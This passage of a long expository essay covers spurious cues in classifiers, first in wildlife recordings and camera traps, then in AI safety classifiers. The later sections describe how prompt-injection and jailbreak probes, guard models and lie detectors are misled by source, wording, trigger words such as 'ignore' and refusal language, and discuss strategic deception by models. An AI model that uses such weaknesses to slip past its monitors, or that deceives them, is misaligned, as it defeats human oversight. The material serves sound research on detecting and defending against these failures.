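| India, mountain forest, grassland and farmland | 91 | 147 | AudioMoth | 0.32 |
| Malaysia, rainforest and oil palm | 14 | 977 | Tascam DR-05 | 0.50 |
| Taiwan, tea plantations | 16 | 165 | Song Meter 4 | 0.22 |
| USA, temperate forest | 1 | 6,734 | Gras-41AC microphone | 0.14 |

The measure R² compares a model's errors with those of a simple guess:

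R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average count)

R² is 1 for a perfect model, 0 for one that always predicts the average count of the test data, and negative for one that does worse than that. When Sethi and colleagues trained a model on one dataset and tested it on another, R² was negative in 11 of the 12 combinations. The exception was the model trained in Taiwan and tested in India, which scored 0.13.

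A model with a negative R² may still have learned something useful, such as which places have more species. Suppose three places have 20, 25 and 30 species and a model predicts 10, 15 and 20. It ranks them perfectly, but its squared errors add up to 300, while the squared differences between the true counts and their average add up to 50, so R² is 1 − 6 = −5. Such offsets are likely here because the surveys counted birds differently. The Malaysian surveys included only birds within 10 metres, the Indian ones had no such limit, and the American lists came from volunteers.

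An offset doesn't affect correlations, but they were inconsistent too. Only four of the 128 embedding numbers, and none of the 60 indices, correlated significantly with the number of species in all four datasets. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the small datasets, because a feature had to explain roughly 8% of the variation to count as significant with 147 recordings, but only about 0.2% with 6,734. But the slopes of the fitted lines also varied between datasets, which makes it harder to use one formula everywhere.

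The scores within datasets may be too high. In Malaysia, each site had 59 to 80 surveys, so a random split almost certainly put every site in both training and test data. A model could recognise the site and predict its usual number of birds. The Malaysian surveys also ran day and night, so a model could predict a low count when it recognised night-time insects. The American dataset had only one site, so recognising it would not help, and its R² was the lowest. India fits this pattern less well. It had the second-highest R² with fewer than two surveys per site, perhaps because its habitats ranged from forest to villages.

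Sethi and colleagues call the random split a best case and think their models probably relied more on signs of good habitat, such as nearby water, than on the birds' voices. Splitting the Malaysian data by site and by hour would test how much of the 0.50 came from site or hour.

The animals, habitat, survey method and recorder all changed from one country to another, so it is unknown how much the recorder contributed to the failures between countries. Its contribution may be modest for the embeddings, because VGGish doesn't use sound above 7,500 hertz.

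Measuring change worked better than predicting counts. In every dataset, recordings that differed more in sound tended to come from surveys that differed more in their bird species. This was also true within each of the 14 Malaysian sites, although the time of day still varied there. In many cases, however, the birds differed but the soundscape hardly did.

Such measures can still be useful within one region. *Soundscapes and deep learning enable tracking biodiversity recovery in tropical forests* found that acoustic indices tracked the return of wildlife along a gradient from active farmland through recovering forest to old growth. It recommends validating the approach regionally before applying it to other gradients. I would also repeat the validation whenever a programme changes its recorders, because a different microphone can change an index computed from raw sound.

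### Embeddings that cluster by site

Researchers often look for site effects by mapping embeddings, as Bricout and colleagues did with their beehive clips. In *Decoding Insect Song*, Isupova, Kuzin and colleagues (2026) did this for a classifier of 19 British grasshoppers and crickets. They put two AudioMoths at each of ten Oxfordshire sites and kept three of the sites out of training.

| Model | Labelled field recordings used in training | AUC at the three unseen sites |
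|---|---|---|
| Perch 2.0, its own predictions | None | 0.454 |
| Perch 2.0 embeddings with a linear classifier | 552 | 0.832 |
| The team's model | None | 0.742 |
| The team's model with field labels | 552 | 0.838 |

Perch did no better than chance on its own, even though its training data included all 19 species. A linear classifier on its embeddings did nearly as well as the best model, so the embeddings evidently contained enough information about the songs. The main reason for Perch's poor result therefore can't be that it receives no sound above 16 kilohertz, where some of these insects are loud. The test is small, with 197 recordings and only four species that occur more than a few times.

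On the map of labelled training clips, some groups came mostly from one site. One consisted almost entirely of long-winged coneheads, a kind of bush-cricket, from a single place. Isupova and colleagues found that the spectrograms in this group mostly showed loud songs lasting the whole clip. Other groups matched particular combinations of species. Songs of the same species also varied in loudness, speed and the number of insects singing, and meadow grasshoppers chirped more slowly at dawn and dusk, when it was cooler. Clips from one site can therefore group together just because its insects sound alike, even if the background and the device have no effect.

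This explanation is reasonable, but the team identified the groups by eye and did not test the explanation. One could match clips of a single species for loudness, speed and time of day, then check whether a simple classifier can still predict the site. One could also compare clips from the paired AudioMoths. If clips from the two units at one site form separate groups, the difference probably comes from the units or their exact positions.

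The equipment did affect the map in another way. AudioMoths add a faint band of sound between about 15 and 25 kilohertz, which was present in all the field recordings. When a song was brief or quiet, this band was the most prominent feature, so clips of different species ended up together. The band is not a confound within the field recordings, because it is there whatever the species, but it could become one when a team combines field and archive recordings, as this one did. The labelled field clips are mostly of a few common species, while the archive recordings cover all 19 species and were mostly made with better microphones. A model could therefore learn to associate the band with those few species.

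Some clustering by recording condition is to be expected when the animal takes up little of the clip. Chen and Yang (2025), in *No Free Lunch from Audio Pretraining in Bioacoustics*, measured how well embeddings grouped clips by their labels, on a scale from 0 to 1. Without further training, a model pretrained on animal sounds scored 0.49 for mosquitoes and 0.20 for dogs. They attribute the difference to the mosquito clips being full of wingbeats, whereas barking fills less than 30% of the dog clips. (The mosquito collection includes both wild and captive insects, so recording conditions may have helped to separate the species.)

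Even a clear cluster by site doesn't show that a classifier uses the site. Suppose each clip's embedding has two numbers. The first is 3 at site A and −3 at site B, and the second is 1 for a cricket and −1 for a grasshopper. A plot of the embeddings shows two distant groups, one per site, regardless of which classifier is used. A classifier that uses only the second number is right every time. Another classifier adds half of the first number to the second and answers "cricket" if the total is positive. It mislabels a grasshopper at site A, because the total is 1.5 − 1 = 0.5.

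A map without site clusters doesn't prove that the classifier is unaffected by site differences. If the first number were only 0.1 at one site and −0.1 at the other, the sites would overlap on the map, but a classifier that multiplied this number by 20 would still make the same mistake.

Studies that measure what an embedding contains have the same limitation. In *Beyond task performance*, Nolasco, Cauzinille and colleagues (2026) predicted 88 acoustic properties from the embeddings of six models. Loudness was the easiest to predict, with an R² of 0.76. Since loudness depends partly on the distance to the animal and the recorder's settings, embeddings will usually contain some information about recording conditions. The researchers state that their method does not yet show which properties a model relies on when it classifies.

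The most direct test of the insect classifier would be to swap background sound between sites, with extra background from a clip's own site as a control. The recordings are already public, and two recorders at ten sites should provide plenty of quiet stretches to use as background.

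## Which tests and dataset designs worked across the cases

Of the seven cases, only the one on individual birds included a background swap. In most of the others, the main evidence is that accuracy fell when the site, day or device changed. The ratings in the fourth column are judgements about how well each study ruled out other causes.

| Section | Cue | How researchers found it | Evidence that a model used it | Remedy | What remained |
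|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual birds | Sound of the territory | Silent stretches; swapped backgrounds | Strong for one chiffchaff classifier, weaker for the rest | Mixing in sound from other territories | Background alone still identified chiffchaffs |
| Camera traps | Scenery | Held-out locations; crops | Moderate; cropping also enlarged the animal | Crops; training on many projects | Twice as many errors on crops at new locations in 2018 |
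| Fishing boats | Deck and camera | Held-out boats; image size; saliency maps | Moderate; relying more on the whole picture hurt on new boats | Crops of the fish | Accuracy 18 points lower on new cameras in a later dataset |
| Beehives | Hive and recording day | Held-out hives; hives that kept their queens | Moderate; colonies also differ | Data from more hives; comparison within a hive | AUC of 0.63 at unfamiliar beekeeping operations |
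| Photographs and clips close in time | Encounter or day | Same turtles, split at random and by date | Fairly strong | Head crops; a vote over each encounter | 12% of encounters wrong on new days |
| Mosquitoes | Microphone and enclosure | One condition held out per species | Suggestive; nobody altered the cue itself | Frozen bird-sound model with MMD | Balanced accuracy of about 0.30 |
| Recorders and regions | Recorder, distance and site | Focal recordings against soundscapes; models moved between countries | Weak; several things changed at once | Broader training; local validation | Species counts failed to transfer in 11 of 12 pairs of datasets |

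The strongest evidence comes from tests that caused smaller drops in accuracy. Swapping backgrounds only slightly reduced the accuracy of most of the bird classifiers, but it is better evidence of what they used because only the background changed. The mosquito baseline lost most of its accuracy under held-out conditions, but no experiment kept the mosquito the same and changed the recording condition.

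Adding variety to the training data has worked more reliably than methods that make data from different conditions look alike. One such method, MMD, helped in the mosquito case, but Koh and colleagues found that another, CORAL, lowered accuracy from 70.3% to 59.5% on tumour images from an unfamiliar hospital.

### What each test can establish

Saliency maps and embedding clusters can suggest which cues to test, but they are the weakest evidence that a model uses a cue. In *Mosquito acoustic identification at unseen recording sites*, the recording condition was slightly easier to decode from the embeddings of BirdAVES, an animal-sound model, than from those of Perch. Yet repeating clips from rare conditions harmed Perch and did not clearly harm BirdAVES.

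A metadata-only baseline measures how much a model could gain from knowing the condition. It may need no training. For the BioDCASE mosquitoes, the clip counts published by Hou and colleagues are enough. One such baseline ignores the sound and labels every clip *Anopheles dirus* in condition D1, *An. stephensi* in D2, *An. minimus* in D3 and D4, and *An. gambiae* in D5. Its balanced accuracy is 0.32 on the clips for training and tuning, almost three times chance, and zero on the held-out clips.

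A high baseline doesn't show that a model took the opportunity. A low one is more conclusive, because if site and date barely predict the species, they can't have inflated a score by much. (A property that nobody recorded still could.)

A grouped split measures how much performance a user would lose in a new place. To check whether the new place is simply harder, researchers also need a model trained on some of its data. When Koh and colleagues moved one of the unfamiliar hospital's ten tissue slides into training, accuracy on the other nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%, so unfamiliarity caused much of the loss. In their data on New York police stops, by contrast, performance differed greatly between locations, but training specifically on the worst locations didn't reduce the differences. They suspect that the data from those places are noisier.

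Neither kind of split shows which cue the model uses. A background-only test comes closer, because accuracy above chance shows that the trained model can predict the label from the background alone. Chance-level accuracy is harder to interpret, because pictures without an animal may differ too much from the training pictures for the model's predictions to be informative.

A background-swap test can show that the cue changes the model's decisions, which is usually the claim in question. As a control, the test also needs a second altered version of each test item, with a different background from the item's own class. The chiffchaff study lacked this control. With pictures, the control also accounts for the visible edges of a pasted animal.

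### A worked example with invented numbers

In an invented example, a classifier of deer and foxes has an accuracy of 0.90 at familiar sites and 0.60 at new ones. At the familiar sites, 80% of the test pictures show deer. The classifier recognises 95% of deer and 70% of foxes, so its accuracy is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.90.

At the new sites, only 40% of the pictures show deer. Reweighting the old results to this mix gives 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.70 = 0.80. The change in species mix alone would lower the score by 0.10, provided that each species looks the same at both kinds of site. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) calls this assumption label shift and warns that methods built on it may not work well when the features change too.

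The researchers then take the old test pictures and give each animal a background from a site where the other species is common. Accuracy falls to 0.75. If accuracy stays at 0.90 in a control that uses backgrounds from sites where the animal's own species is common, the classifier evidently uses the background, and misleading backgrounds lower its accuracy by 0.15 on these pictures. The drop at the new sites could be smaller, because the backgrounds there may be unfamiliar and point to neither species.

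It is tempting to subtract both losses from the total of 0.30 and blame the remaining 0.05 on harder pictures. But the background may matter more for one species than for the other. Suppose the swap lowered recognition from 95% to 85% for deer and from 70% to 35% for foxes. That gives 0.75 with the old mix, as observed, but only 0.55 with the new one:

| Species mix | Original backgrounds | Swapped backgrounds |
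|---|---|---|
| Old, 80% deer | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| New, 40% deer | 0.80 | 0.55 |

Changing both the mix and the background lowers performance by 0.35, but how much each accounts for depends on which changes first, and either order is valid. If the mix changes first, it accounts for 0.10 and the background for 0.25. If the background changes first, it accounts for 0.15 and the mix for 0.20. The total exceeds the classifier's actual drop of 0.30 at the new sites, so either the swapped backgrounds misled the classifier more than the real backgrounds there did, or something else at the new sites made the task easier.

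The 0.75 doesn't determine the bottom right figure. If the swap had lowered recognition to 78% for deer and 63% for foxes, the old species mix would still give 0.75, but the new one would give 0.69. Researchers should report the effect of a swap for each species.

More general methods also depend on the order. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) divides a change in a model's average loss, ℓ, into two parts:

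E₁[ℓ] − E₀[ℓ] = (E₁[Z₀] − E₀[Z₀]) + E₁[Z₁ − Z₀]

E₀ and E₁ are averages over the old and new data. Z₀ and Z₁ are the average losses on a given input under the old and new relationships between inputs and labels. The first part comes from changing the inputs, and the second from then changing the relationship. Reversing the order could change the size of each part but not the total.

Comparing the datasets is harder when some inputs occur in only one of them. If it never snowed at the old sites, their pictures can't show how well the model would have recognised foxes in snow. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) therefore compares how inputs relate to labels only on inputs common to both datasets, and measures the effect of changes in inputs separately.

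A more direct test would paste animals from the new sites' pictures onto familiar backgrounds that appear equally often with both species. If this raised accuracy from 0.60 to 0.70, and pasting the animals onto other backgrounds from the new sites left it at 0.60, the new scenery would account for a drop of about 0.10 in accuracy at those sites.

### Crossed and nested designs

Much of this work would be unnecessary if class and condition varied independently in the data. In a crossed design, every class occurs under every condition, while in a nested design each class has its own conditions. The table shows the number of pictures in a small example of each design.

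| Class | Crossed, site A | Crossed, site B | Nested, site A | Nested, site B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deer | 50 | 50 | 100 | 0 |
| Foxes | 50 | 50 | 0 | 100 |

In the nested data, the 100 pictures of deer are also the 100 pictures from site A. A model that uses only the animal and one that uses only the scenery can both classify all 200 pictures correctly, and would then get the same score on any test set drawn from them. Holding out site A for testing leaves no deer in the training data.

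Changes to the training method can't solve this either. Reweighting fails because the two empty cells contain no examples to reweight, and aligning the sites with MMD would also merge the species, since each site has only one. In the crossed data, the scenery doesn't predict the species, so a model that relies on it will be wrong half the time.

Separating the animal from its background requires information from outside the dataset. A pretrained model may favour the animal because of what it learned elsewhere, but we can't tell from the 200 pictures whether it does. Stowell and colleagues also had a nested design, with one territory per chiffchaff. Mixing in other backgrounds helped because it created artificial versions of the missing combinations of bird and background. This works for sounds that are added to the song, but it wouldn't remove the effect of a microphone that changes the song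 itself.

In most real collections, species and recording conditions are partly confounded. The BioDCASE mosquitoes have 45 possible combinations of species and condition. Of these, 29 contain clips, and the official split leaves 20 in the training set. Condition D1 contains all nine species, with 66 to 1,820 clips each, so a team could train and test within D1, where knowing the condition doesn't help identify the species. In the four-country collection that Hou and colleagues used earlier, five species come only from Tanzania. *Mosquito acoustic identification at unseen recording sites* reports a search for another animal-sound collection on which to repeat its rebalancing experiment, but none was suitable because the candidates tied species to sites.

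A dataset can also be crossed for one property and nested for another. In the beehive recordings by Nolasco and colleagues, queen state was crossed with hive but not with day. The mosquitoes in D1 may also have had separate cages or recording days, and the published table wouldn't show this.

### Backgrounds mixed on purpose

Because field recordings are rarely crossed, it helps to check the tests on data where researchers control the confound. *SpurAudio* (Abu Ayoub, Tukan and Mualem, 2026) paired each of 38 classes of foreground sound, such as coughs, crows and chainsaws, with four classes of background, such as rain or sirens. The background in each mixture was 8 decibels quieter than the foreground. Annotators kept 16,378 of 50,116 mixtures, discarding those in which the two sounds were too similar, one drowned out the other, or something else was audible.

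Each test task has five classes, with one or five labelled examples of each, and a model must classify ten new clips per class. In the matched version, the examples and new clips of each class have the same backgrounds. In the mismatched version, their backgrounds differ, and those in the new clips may also occur with other classes. Both versions have background sound, so noise alone is unlikely to explain a difference between their results.

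The table shows results for a method that averages the embeddings of each class's examples and assigns each new clip to the class with the nearest average. Random guessing would score 20%.

| Source of the embeddings | Examples per class | Matched backgrounds | Mismatched backgrounds | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conv64, a small network | 5 | 71.94% | 61.17% | 10.77 points |
| CLAP, pretrained on sounds and descriptions | 1 | 88.99% | 85.16% | 3.83 points |
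| CLAP | 5 | 95.30% | 86.98% | 8.32 points |
| Wav2Vec 2.0, pretrained on speech | 5 | 50.79% | 39.15% | 11.64 points |

With five examples per class, every method in the study, including those that used large pretrained models, was less accurate on mismatched backgrounds. The extra examples also helped much less on mismatched backgrounds. Going from one example to five raised CLAP's accuracy by 6.3 points with matched backgrounds but by only 1.8 with mismatched ones, probably because averaging removes what is peculiar to one recording and keeps what the examples share, including the background. A team that labels more clips from the same site could see a similarly misleading rise in its test score.

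Abu Ayoub and colleagues also tested new clips with no background at all. Accuracy was higher than with mismatched backgrounds but lower than with matched ones, even though removing noise should make a clip easier to classify. They conclude that the models were using the background as a shortcut. That is probably right, though clean clips also differ from the noisy examples, which could itself lower accuracy. Accuracy fell further in a harder version, where every background in a class's examples also occurred in the new clips of the other classes. This suggests that misleading associations between backgrounds and classes cause some of the loss in accuracy, but the harder version also used more car horns and crying babies, which may mask the foreground more.

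The choice of classifier mattered a good deal. A classifier called Proto-LP cut CLAP's difference from 8.32 to 1.75 points. It classifies all 50 new clips together by spreading labels between similar clips. The paper describes such improvements as an order of magnitude, but the difference shrank by a factor of about three to seven for the four main pretrained models. With Wav2Vec 2.0 it barely changed, at 11.14 points. Proto-LP's test batches also had ten clips of every class, whereas a recorder in a forest will mostly pick up a few common species.

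The test tasks use only eight foreground classes, two of them animals, and a siren is much more conspicuous than a microphone's frequency response. The results are therefore good evidence that backgrounds can change the decisions of large pretrained models, but they don't show how large the effect is in wildlife recordings.

### An order of work for a new dataset

1. Record the metadata during collection: the site, exact position, device serial number, housing, date, time and recordist. Keep some recordings without animals for the background tests. Missing metadata are hard to reconstruct later, as Adam and colleagues found with undated photographs.

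2. Tabulate class by condition, with a separate table for each property, since site may be crossed with class while date is not. Mark the empty cells and any class with only one filled cell. A metadata-only baseline can come straight from these tables.

3. Split the data by whatever will be new in use, and set aside some groups that nobody tests on until the end.

4. Run the background-only test, which is cheap, then the background swap with its same-class control. Report both by class as well as on average. If the swap has little effect but accuracy still falls in new places, look at the species mix, the difficulty of the recordings and the device before changing the training method.

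5. Collect the missing combinations, starting with the classes that the swap harmed most. Exchanging two recorders halfway through a season crosses device with site for little more than the cost of a visit. Where full crossing is impractical, matched pairs help, such as the queenless and queenright colonies that Abdollahi and colleagues matched by date and size. Use the first new recordings for testing, because even a few deer from site B can show whether the model calls them foxes, and add later ones to the training data. If an animal never leaves its territory, record it on more days and with other devices, and vary the background by mixing.

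## Spurious cues in safety classifiers

Like ecologists, companies that run AI chatbots have far too much data to sort by hand, in their case text. They use safety classifiers, which label text or a model's internal states as harmful, deceptive or otherwise unwanted. A filter, or guard model, screens user messages or chatbot replies and blocks those it labels as unwanted. A probe is a small classifier trained on a language model's activations, the long lists of numbers the model computes as it processes text. Probes are much like the linear classifiers that ecologists train on Perch embeddings. Some probes are trained to detect malicious prompts and others to detect lies.

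Malicious prompts include direct requests for dangerous help, jailbreaks (prompts worded to get a model to drop its safety rules) and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material such as an email that the model is handling for someone else. Developers usually collect malicious and harmless examples from different places, so the ecological terms carry over fairly directly:

| In wildlife recordings | In text | How it can give away the label |
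|---|---|---|
| Site | Source dataset | One collection has only attacks, another only ordinary emails |
| Microphone or camera | Formatting, or the chat template that marks who is speaking | Only one class has a certain layout |
| Recording day | Collection batch, or the model that wrote the text | One model wrote the harmless examples and another the harmful ones |

### Holding out whole source datasets

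In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) pooled 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. Two of the datasets used the same instructions for guarding a password, so Fomin merged them, which left 17 sources. Six sources had only malicious prompts and five had only harmless ones, so for those 11, the source alone determines whether a prompt is malicious.

Fomin trained a simple probe on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. The probe's AUC was 0.996 under a random split and 0.912 when Fomin held out each source in turn. Across four language models, the gap between the two AUCs ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

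The published counts are enough to compute a baseline that uses only each prompt's source. Giving every prompt the majority label of its source would be right about 90% of the time, and ranking prompts by the share of malicious ones in their source would give an AUC of about 0.97. A probe could come close to this ranking, since another simple classifier identified the correct source from the same activations 89% of the time. No ranking by source alone can beat 0.97, so the AUC of 0.996 must also reflect differences between prompts from the same source, but those differences may not apply to any other source.

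Six of the datasets have official test sets, which allow a closer comparison.

| Source | Accuracy with the source in training | Accuracy with the source held out |
|---|---|---|
| Mosscap, attempts to extract a password | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Jayavibhav, jailbreaks and harmless prompts | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Qualifire, jailbreaks and harmless prompts | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron, ordinary business emails | 99.2% | 82.6% |
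| Deepset, injections and harmless prompts | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| SafeGuard, injections and harmless prompts | 97.9% | 96.7% |

The middle column shows that most of these prompts are not inherently hard, though the two columns use different samples from each source. When the Enron emails were held out, the probe flagged about one in six of them as malicious.

Holding out a source removes its wording and layout from training, along with its kind of attack and its labelling rules, which may differ from those of other collections. Fomin tested the effect of attack type by holding out whole categories. Accuracy on two sets of directly harmful requests fell from 71.1% to 44.6% when neither set was in training, so the probe needed examples of that kind. For injections hidden in outside material, accuracy was about the same with the other injection datasets in training (62.3%) as without them (61.6%),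 so the probe had apparently learned little from one injection dataset that helped with another.

A source with only one class can also produce a misleadingly good score. InjecAgent consists of 1,054 transcripts in which a tool, such as a shop's product database, returns text containing a malicious instruction. With this source held out, the probe on Llama 3.1 8B caught 98.9% of them, while the one on Qwen 3.5 2B caught none. The five harmless sources contain emails and ordinary prompts but no tool transcripts, so the Llama probe may have detected the injections or may flag anything in that format. Testing it on harmless tool transcripts would show which, and these are easy to produce, unlike a missing combination of bird and territory.

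None of the seven remedies that Fomin tried came close to closing the gap. They changed accuracy on held-out sources by between −1.75 and +0.7 points. One penalised features that reveal the source, as Beery and colleagues had done with camera locations. The result is unsurprising because so many sources contain only one class. Hiding the source therefore also hides much of the label, as with nested sites. Accuracy fell most when Fomin removed the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the source. Removing 16 random directions had almost no effect.

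### Removing the harmful content

Language researchers ran a kind of background-only test on text years before this. In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The hypothesis alone shouldn't reveal the answer. Yet in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018), a model given only the hypothesis did significantly better than always choosing the most common label on six of ten datasets. The paper suggests that word choice and grammar revealed the answer. For example, if the people who wrote the contradictions often used the word "nobody", a model could learn to answer "contradiction" whenever that word appears. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) still uses the method, training a hypothesis-only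 model as part of an attempt to reduce such effects.

That test is easy to run because the task comes in two parts and the label depends on both. A harmful request is usually a single piece of text, so researchers have to remove the harmful content and leave the rest unchanged. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to replace the harmful words in several benchmarks with harmless ones while keeping the grammar, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread.

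Probes that recognised at least 98% of the original harmful prompts also flagged between 63% and 92% of the harmless versions. The paper reports this as a fall in accuracy to as low as 8%, which could be misread as the probes no longer reacting to the text. The team then had GPT-4o paraphrase the harmless versions of two benchmarks, and the probes classified 83% to 100% of them correctly. Sentence patterns therefore mattered a great deal, but it is less clear that the probes ignored harmful meaning altogether. A useful control would be to paraphrase the harmful originals in the same way and check that the probes still flag them.

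Wang and colleagues also tested probes on data from unfamiliar sources. One probe, trained on the activations of Google's Gemma 3 27B, flagged none of the harmful requests in the HarmBench benchmark but about 10% of the harmless ones in the Dolly collection. Lowering its threshold could not fully solve this, because a threshold low enough to catch the HarmBench requests would flag even more of Dolly.

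Wang and colleagues' argument from word counts is weaker. A classifier that only counts words and short phrases was 84% to 100% accurate on familiar sources, which they take as a sign that the probes rely on surface patterns too. But a word such as "bomb" is part of what makes a request harmful, and a good classifier should use it. Stronger evidence is that the probes flagged 40% to 80% of the harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a computer program).

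When the team asked the language models whether a prompt was harmful, the models were right at least 96% of the time, so they had information that the probes did not use. Asking is less reliable for detecting prompt injections. In Fomin's tests, Llama 3.1 8B caught between 11% and 93% of injections depending on the question's wording, and the wording that caught the most also flagged 19% of harmless prompts.

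The best-controlled experiments change one feature of a harmless prompt at a time. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, using language models fine-tuned to reject prompt injections. Adding one word common in attacks raised false refusals by up to 50%, while adding a technical term of similar length did not. The technical term serves as a control, like the same-class background in a swap test.

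They also put two harmless exam questions into one prompt. Llama 3 with a defence called StruQ refused the first question 6% of the time and the second 90% of the time. Without StruQ, it refused them 0.5% and 4% of the time.

*InjecGuard* (2024) had already reported that guards had learned to treat single words such as "ignore" as signs of an attack. It introduced NotInject, a set of harmless prompts containing such words. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), a guard called Granite flagged 1.8% of the NotInject prompts with one trigger word and 10.6% of those with three, while ShieldGemma flagged none. The counts are small (10.6% is 12 prompts), and a guard that never flagged anything would also score perfectly on this set.

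### Cues left by the way developers made the data

Developers often use a language model to write training examples, and a classifier can then learn to rely on patterns in the model's writing. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (2024), Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic report finding such a cue while building a classifier for prompts about biological weapons. They describe the work as preliminary. Dictionary learning re-expresses a model's activations as a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Ideally, each feature represents one thing a person can recognise, so researchers can see what a classifier has learned.

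One feature that counted strongly towards "harmless" responded to instructions about academic formatting, such as word limits and italic headings. It was active in 10% to 15% of prompts in three of the synthetic datasets, and most of those prompts were harmless. When the team removed the feature and retrained the classifier, it did worse on several synthetic datasets but no differently on the one labelled "human". We would expect this result if the cue came from how a batch of data was collected, since such a cue helps only on text produced by the same process.

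The same work has an example of the microphone problem. Classifiers did better when their training text had the same speaker tags as the language model's own training data. A mismatch can lower performance even if the tags are unrelated to the label. If only the harmful examples had tags, the tags would become a confound.

Fomin later turned this kind of inspection into a measurement. For each feature, the retention score *r* compares its weight *w* in a classifier trained on all sources with its weight *w*₋ᵢ when source *i* is left out:

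*r* = the smallest value of *w*₋ᵢ / *w* over all sources

A feature with *r* near 1 is useful whichever sources are in the training data. One feature had an *r* of 0.03 because it lost nearly all its weight when the Jayavibhav data were missing. Of the 50 most important features for Llama 3.1 8B, 14 had an *r* below 0.5. That cut-off is arbitrary, and other reasonable choices give shares from 14% to 56%.

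Removing those 14 features hardly changed performance on held-out sources. Other features seem to have taken their place, so Fomin does not claim that such cues cause the gap. Dictionary features are good for finding suspicious cues, but deleting the suspicious-looking ones may achieve little.

Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, traced another cue, refusal language, to the models that wrote the training examples. To train a classifier that judges chatbot answers, developers often have safety-trained models write the harmless answers and models without such training write the harmful ones. Safety-trained models tend to refuse harmful requests, so in WildGuardMix, a widely used training set, all 10,651 refusals of harmful requests have the label "unharmful". Refusals are usually harmless, but an answer can contain both refusal language and harmful content.

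The team kept the harmful content of test answers fixed and varied only the refusal language, with neutral sentences as a control. Guards trained on WildGuardMix or a similar dataset changed their verdicts much more often in response to refusal language than to neutral sentences. The difference was small for two guards trained on data with more varied harmless answers. The comparison of refusal language with neutral sentences is as close to a controlled background swap as anything in this field. The comparison between guards is less secure because they differ in more than their training data. Safety-trained and other models may also differ in style in ways that nobody has listed, and having both kinds of model write both harmful and harmless answers would weaken all of these cues at once.

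### Lie detectors and the prompts that produce lies

Researchers training a lie detector usually get examples of lying by telling a model to lie or play a part. The label can then be predicted from the instruction. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters, using 8,916 answers from three language models. The models answered factual questions both as ordinary assistants and as one of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician.

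In the first test, the true answers follow the ordinary prompt and the false ones follow the character prompt, so a detector that used only the prompt would score perfectly. In the second, the true and false answers both follow the character prompt.

| What the probe was trained on | AUC, different prompts | AUC, same prompt |
|---|---|---|
| True and false replies in the same context | 0.906 | 0.901 |
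| True and false statements of fact in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 |
| True facts after an instruction to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 |
| The model's answer to "Did you lie?", after a prompt to be honest or deceptive | 0.901 | 0.328 |
| The team's own data, including instructions to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 |

In the first two rows, the prompts in the training data contained no information about the label, and the probes did almost equally well on both tests. In the next two rows, the prompts revealed the label, and the probes fell below chance. Two more probes of that kind, not in the table, lost 0.10 and 0.12. These results are for Llama 3.3 70B, and the failures on the second test were often worse on the other two models.

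An AUC well below 0.5 points to a reversed cue, as it did with the beehives. In the second test, the false answer follows the prompt. A separate test checked for this cue using simple sums, where the correct answer broke a formatting instruction and the wrong answer followed it. All but one of the earlier probes scored below 0.4, so they ranked wrong answers that followed the instruction as more truthful than correct answers that broke it. The exception scored 0.956, but it had ranked answers the wrong way round in the first persona test.

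The team's own probe scored 1.000 on the sums, which isn't surprising, because its training data included correct answers that disobeyed an instruction. Its score of 0.976 on the characters is more impressive. However, neither persona test includes false answers after the ordinary assistant prompt. Researchers can fill such a gap by writing the answers into the transcript themselves, as von Klinski and colleagues did for the true answers in the second test. There also seem to be unidentified cues. On Gemma 4, one of the other models, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three of the team's tests for known confounds but scored 0.171 when both answers followed the character prompt.

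Researchers also disagree about the labels, which is a more basic difficulty. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested two existing deception probes on statements that are false but not meant to deceive, such as sarcasm, translations of someone else's lie and the beliefs of a medieval peasant. They labelled all of these honest, and the probes often flagged them. Von Klinski and colleagues count flagging a medieval physician's false claims as a success, so the same behaviour can be a correct detection in one study and a false alarm in the other. Von Klinski and colleagues judge a statement against what the model says as an ordinary assistant, because a reader is misinformed whatever the reason, while Gupta and colleagues are interested in the intent to deceive. Camera-trap labels are less ambiguous in this respect, because a blurred deer may be hard to identify but researchers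 agree on what a deer is.

In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers lack examples of strategic deception that they can label with confidence. A model may say something false as a trained reflex, as part of a role, or because the prompt changed what it believes. When they told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, it was very hard to convince it otherwise. They think its claims to be Qwen are better described as expressing a changed belief than as lies.

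They also asked Gemini 2.5 Pro who had probably written the prompts in MASK, a test of honesty. It often guessed an AI safety researcher, which it seldom did for prompts from real users. This suggests another possible confound. If a probe is trained on deceptive examples from contrived scenarios and honest ones from ordinary use, it could learn to recognise contrived scenarios instead of deception.

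One way around the labelling problem is to read the reasoning that many models write before they answer, and to label an example deceptive if the model states an intention to deceive. Smith and colleagues point out that this creates another confound, because every example labelled deceptive then contains talk of deception and a detector may respond only to that talk. Any deception that the model doesn't write down is labelled "honest". Holding out whole datasets would not reveal the problem if all of them were labelled this way.

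### Where the comparison with wildlife recordings fails

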